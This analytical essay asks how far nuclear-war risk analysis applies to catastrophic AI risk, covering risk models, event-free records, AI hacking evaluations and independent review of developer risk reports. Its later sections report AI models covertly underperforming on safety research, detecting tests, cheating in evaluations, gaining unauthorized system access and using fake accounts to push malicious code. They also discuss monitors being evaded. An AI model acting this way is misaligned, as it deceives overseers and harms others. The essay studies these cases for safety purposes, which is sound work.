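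The one direct comparison between human and simulated experts is a reason for caution about the totals. Their probability estimates differed by only 6 percent on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to tackle first. This is much the same position as the National Academies committee's.

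Their model also shows when relative risk can't be used. If AI doubles the number of attackers and raises their chance of success by half, expected damage triples, whatever it was before. But some attacks don't happen at all today. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers targeting the control systems of a uranium processing plant. Multiplying a baseline of zero still gives zero, so the analyst has to estimate the absolute risk. A takeover by AI has the same problem, since without AI its probability is zero. Analysts can still compare two policies for AI, but they can't estimate the probability of a takeover from a historical rate.

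A second risk model compares ways of releasing an AI system. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimate how much harm an AI model would add if anyone could use it through a public interface, then scale that figure up or down for other kinds of access. Their main evidence about AI capabilities is a simulated attack on a corporate network, in which Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, though newer models have since surpassed that result.

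They compare the added harm with $1 billion, a damage figure California and New York use to define catastrophic risk from AI. To keep the added harm below that figure, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would allow. This implies that public release would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year.

That number is very uncertain, because Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves as illustrations and neglect correlation between the stages of an attack. The $1 billion limit in California's law also applies to a single incident, not a year of crime. But some of their conclusions depend much less on the starting value than others. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the added harm from public release falls to about $13 billion, which is still far above the limit. The conclusion about releasing the model only to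 trusted users can change with the inputs. So even a very uncertain absolute estimate can be enough to decide about some options, though not all.

### Routes missing from the model

The main objection to breaking a risk into parts is that an analyst can estimate every part well and still miss the route that leads to catastrophe. The National Academies committee feared this for nuclear war. Murray and colleagues accept that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach. Analysts also can't check a model of catastrophic AI risk against past catastrophes, so a missing route could go unnoticed until it was too late.

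Jackson and colleagues reply that an incomplete model can still be useful if people treat its result as a lower bound. It would be a poor basis for declaring a system safe, but it could still help to rank safeguards. Two models might disagree widely about the expected damage and yet agree that safeguard A is better than B and that B is better than C. If models built on different assumptions keep producing the same order, decision makers have more reason to trust it. (Malcolm Murray co-wrote both papers, so this defense comes partly from someone who builds such models.)

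This is a good reply when the safeguards act on the same route, but it is weaker when one of them also protects against routes that nobody has modeled. Suppose the known routes carry a risk of 1 percent and the unknown ones a risk of 4 percent. Safeguard A halves the risk from the known routes and does nothing about the others, while safeguard B cuts the risk from every route by a quarter. A model of the known routes would show A removing 0.5 percentage points and B only 0.25, but B removes 1.25 points once the unknown routes are counted. Several models could give the same wrong ranking if they all left out the same routes.

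The National Academies committee found that analysts can compare the security of two nuclear sites better than they can estimate the probability of a theft at either one. It considered even the comparison uncertain, partly because thieves may exploit a weakness the assessors never thought of. The same uncertainty is a reason to give extra weight to AI safeguards that would work however the trouble began, such as a reliable way to shut a system down, even when they rank lower in a risk model than more specialized ones.

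## How far the comparison between nuclear war and AI holds

The National Academies committee drew its conclusions from studying the risk of nuclear war. Whether those conclusions also apply to AI depends on how much evidence there is, how quickly the danger changes, whether there is an opponent who adapts, and whether outsiders can check the analysis.

### Years without a catastrophe

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that record puts a rough limit on the risk. If the risk is p every year and the years are independent, the chance of getting through n years without an event is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound:

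*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

The 81 years since 1945 without nuclear use put an upper bound of about 3.6 percent on the annual risk. If the risk had been higher, the chance of going that long without nuclear use would have been less than 5 percent. People have used AI chatbots widely for only four years, so the same calculation gives a bound of about 53 percent for AI. Four years is too short a period to rule out much, so the higher bound doesn't necessarily mean that AI is more dangerous.

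| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without the event | Chance of 4 years without the event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 92 percent | 99.6 percent |
| 1 percent | 44 percent | 96 percent |
| 3.6 percent | 5 percent | 86 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.02 percent | 66 percent |

The nuclear record is strong evidence against a risk of 10 percent per year, which Hellman also rejected. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between 1 percent and 0.1 percent, where most of the serious disagreement lies. The AI record can't rule out 10 percent. Waiting is not a practical way to improve either estimate, since lowering the upper bound to 1 percent would take 298 years without an event.

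The formula also assumes that the risk is constant. If it varies, the record limits only the total risk over the whole period. Suppose the risk of nuclear war was 0.5 percent in each of the first 80 years and 20 percent in the 81st. There would still have been a 54 percent chance of no war, so a long peace is compatible with a high current risk. This problem is worse for AI because the chatbots of 2022 were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, which makes their record weak evidence about current systems. If only the past year is comparable, the upper bound on annual risk is 95 percent.

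Extinction poses a further difficulty because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how far this weakens survival as evidence that the risk was low.

### What near misses add

Counting close calls barely lowers the upper bound on the yearly risk of nuclear war. Suppose historians agree on ten close calls since 1945. None led to war, so the same formula puts the chance that a close call ends in war at no more than 26 percent. Ten close calls in 81 years at 26 percent each gives an upper bound of 3.2 percent per year, only slightly below the bound calculated without them. With 100 close calls, the bound is 3.6 percent. A longer list helps only if analysts can judge how close each incident came to war, and even the people who managed the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about that.

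How close an incident came to nuclear war also depends on where it happened. In January 2018 a false warning of a North Korean missile went out in Hawaii. The National Academies committee says the US government did not overreact because other sensors showed no attack, the officers quickly admitted their mistake, and officials thought an attack was unlikely. The same false alarm could have been far more dangerous in North Korea, which has fewer sensors, whose officers might be afraid to admit an error, and whose leaders could well have believed that an American attack was coming. Scouras, in *Reflections*, describes the study of close calls as "a necessary, but incomplete and uncertain, guide to the future".

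AI companies have much better records of near misses than any historian of nuclear weapons has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. It found the fourth later, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

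Even so, the four incidents are weaker evidence than four independent events would be, just as the ten envelopes of radioactive minerals in Japan were not ten independent attacks. All four incidents happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner, and they share a cause. The partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

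### Testing AI directly

Developers can test an AI model thousands of times, and the formula for the upper bound applies to test runs as well as to years. If a certain kind of failure never occurs in 10,000 independent runs, the upper bound on its probability is 0.03 percent per run.

If people use the model 10 million times a day, a bound of 0.03 percent on the failure rate per run still allows about 3,000 failures a day. The tests also have to measure what the testers intended. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. It has also found that a model's measured ability depends on how much computing power the testers allow.

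The evidence on AI therefore supports both halves of the committee's position, perhaps more strongly than the evidence on nuclear war does. There are fewer years of data from which to estimate the overall risk, but many more ways to study its components. The component estimates deserve more weight if failure rates in tests match those in ordinary use. Companies could check this for common failures by comparing their test results with records of how the model behaves for customers, but the rarest and worst failures would remain hard to check.

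### How quickly an estimate ages

The National Academies committee warned that past data are valid only if the system has not changed, and that analysts have to revisit their technical assumptions whenever someone modifies the system. The nuclear danger usually takes years to change. Scouras describes how American concern moved from Russia to terrorism after 2001, then to North Korea, Russia and China. He considers any projection of a decade or more "inherently suspect".

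Estimates for AI can go out of date in months. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Anterola and colleagues used a figure of six in ten for the same model. AISI's experts had built a chain of weaknesses into the network for the attacker to follow.

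By December AISI had a much harder network, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design had passed a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped its last attempt, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

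These results do not give the probability of a successful attack on a real company because, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the quickest attack took only 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. An analyst who had put April's 30 percent success rate into a risk model would, eight months later, have been using a low figure from an easier problem.

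Forecasts of the trend proved just as unreliable. AISI measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can complete reliably, where length is the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models improved faster still. The first estimate implies 2.8-fold growth over a year, and the second implies 5.9-fold growth.

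A serious problem for any figure that covers the period to 2100 is that it has to include systems nobody has designed yet. Component estimates also need a date and regular updates because AI systems change. Comparisons between options may stay valid for longer, but no one has yet shown that they do. A monitor that works best on today's models might be easy for the next generation to evade. Researchers could test this by ranking several safeguards on one generation of models and repeating the exercise on the next. If the order stays the same while the failure rates change, the case for using relative risk is as good for AI as the committee thought it was for nuclear weapons.

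### Opponents who adapt

Unlike a cooling pump, which fails without intent, a terrorist might wait for the moment when an attack would do the most harm. The probability of an attack can therefore change as soon as someone acts on an estimate of it. The National Academies committee reviewed two methods that take this into account.

Game theory studies situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. Suppose an attacker can strike one of two sites and the defender can guard only one. An attack on a guarded site fails. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 3 units at the first site or 1 at the second. If every past attack was on the first site, a defender relying on that record would always guard it, but the attacker would then switch to the second site and the defender would lose 1. The defender does better to choose at random, guarding the first site with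 probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. The expected loss then falls to 0.75 whichever site is attacked (3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4), so the attacker gains nothing by switching.

Predicting an attack depends on knowing what the attacker wants and knows. In adversarial risk analysis, the analyst takes one side and assigns probabilities to the opponent's goals, resources, beliefs and ways of reasoning, then uses them to estimate the probability of each action the opponent might take. The committee thought this method might work when there are few opponents, as in a nuclear threat by North Korea, but would be hard to use for opportunistic terrorists.

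The National Academies were slow to accept such models. Their reports of 2006, 2011 and 2013 largely concluded that modeling an adversary's intent with methods such as PRA was not feasible. In 2016, a report on the lessons of the Fukushima nuclear accident accepted that risk assessments could include intent, which the 2023 National Academies committee called "a notable shift". That acceptance does not show that the methods work, and Scouras considers PRA far less mature for problems with adaptive actors than for engineered systems. He cites a 2008 Academies report that sharply criticized Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism.

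People who misuse AI are clearly opponents of this kind. It is harder to say whether an AI system can be one, but it would not need motives. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without wanting anything, and developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a test may end up with one that is merely good at passing the test.

There are some signs of the problem. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a model that did worse work on some safety research without disclosing that it had done so. In an isolated test environment run by AISI, an AI agent worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of a person running the system. Recognizing a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in one, and the experts disagree about how often that happens. During another AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real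 developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or awareness of being tested.

The bound of 0.03 percent depends heavily on how often the model detects that it is being tested. If a model always behaves well when it detects a test, and it detects nine tests out of ten, only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean runs are evidence about its behavior elsewhere. The bound then rises to 0.3 percent. If the model detects every test, the runs provide no bound.

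This favors the skeptics because it weakens AI's main advantage over nuclear war as a subject for risk analysis, though it does not eliminate that advantage. A developer can still put copies of a model in the same situation and change only the clues that suggest a test, which nobody can do with a foreign leader. If the model's behavior stays the same across many such pairs, analysts have less reason to treat it as an opponent, and ordinary failure rates become more credible. If its behavior changes, they will need something closer to adversarial risk analysis, with separate estimates for a model that behaves consistently and one whose behavior in tests conceals what it would do in use.

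### Trust and secrecy

Even a sound estimate is of little use to people who can't check it. The National Academies committee wrote in conclusion 7-1 that risk analyses are most valuable when their methods and assumptions are clear, others can replicate the process, people trust it, and it addresses the decision at hand. A recent review of a risk report by Anthropic is a good case for applying these standards to AI.

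Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means that AI systems act on goals their developers did not intend. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. If they are right, the low rating depends mainly on limited capabilities, and capabilities change faster than any other feature of AI.

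Anthropic's method is fairly clear because it divides the argument into numbered claims, for example that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that existing measures would probably limit the harm. A critic can accept one claim and reject another, much as a skeptic can replace a single figure in Hellman's estimate. But the claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and the National Academies committee warned that people translate such words into a wide range of numbers.

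The review was much harsher about the strength of the argument. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This matters because a "low" rating is weak evidence if the method would often give it even when the risk is high. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high, and the method gives a "low" rating 95 percent of the time when the risk really is low. If it would also give that rating 70 percent of the time when the risk is high, the rating lowers the reader's estimate only to about 16 percent. If it would make that mistake only 10 percent of the time, the estimate falls to under 3 percent.

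Outsiders cannot replicate the review, because METR worked from Anthropic's internal report and the public version leaves out some of the evidence. Examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a reader of that version would conclude.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers state that they did not change their conclusions. However, they relied entirely on Anthropic's own account and describe their work as "relatively lightweight".

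METR soon got more access, but it was limited in what it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

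The restricted parts of the Academies' Phase II report leave readers in a similar position. Governments and companies can have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help an attacker. Anthropic's case differs because it also has a commercial interest in what it withholds and is assessing its own products. A statement from METR that the withheld evidence makes the monitoring look worse is therefore worth more than a general assurance that someone has seen everything.

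The finding about monitoring is also the part of the METR review most relevant to a decision, because it gives Anthropic something to fix. On this point, the review supports the committee's preference for narrow questions.

Even with better access, such reviews would need to be tested for reliability. Scouras recommends that several teams assess nuclear risk independently, because their disagreements would be informative and nobody could just repeat one study's result. AI companies could give two outside teams the same confidential evidence and let them publish their conclusions separately. The companies could also plant a known flaw in a model and see whether the reviewers find it. AISI has already used an "auditing game" to evaluate ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform.
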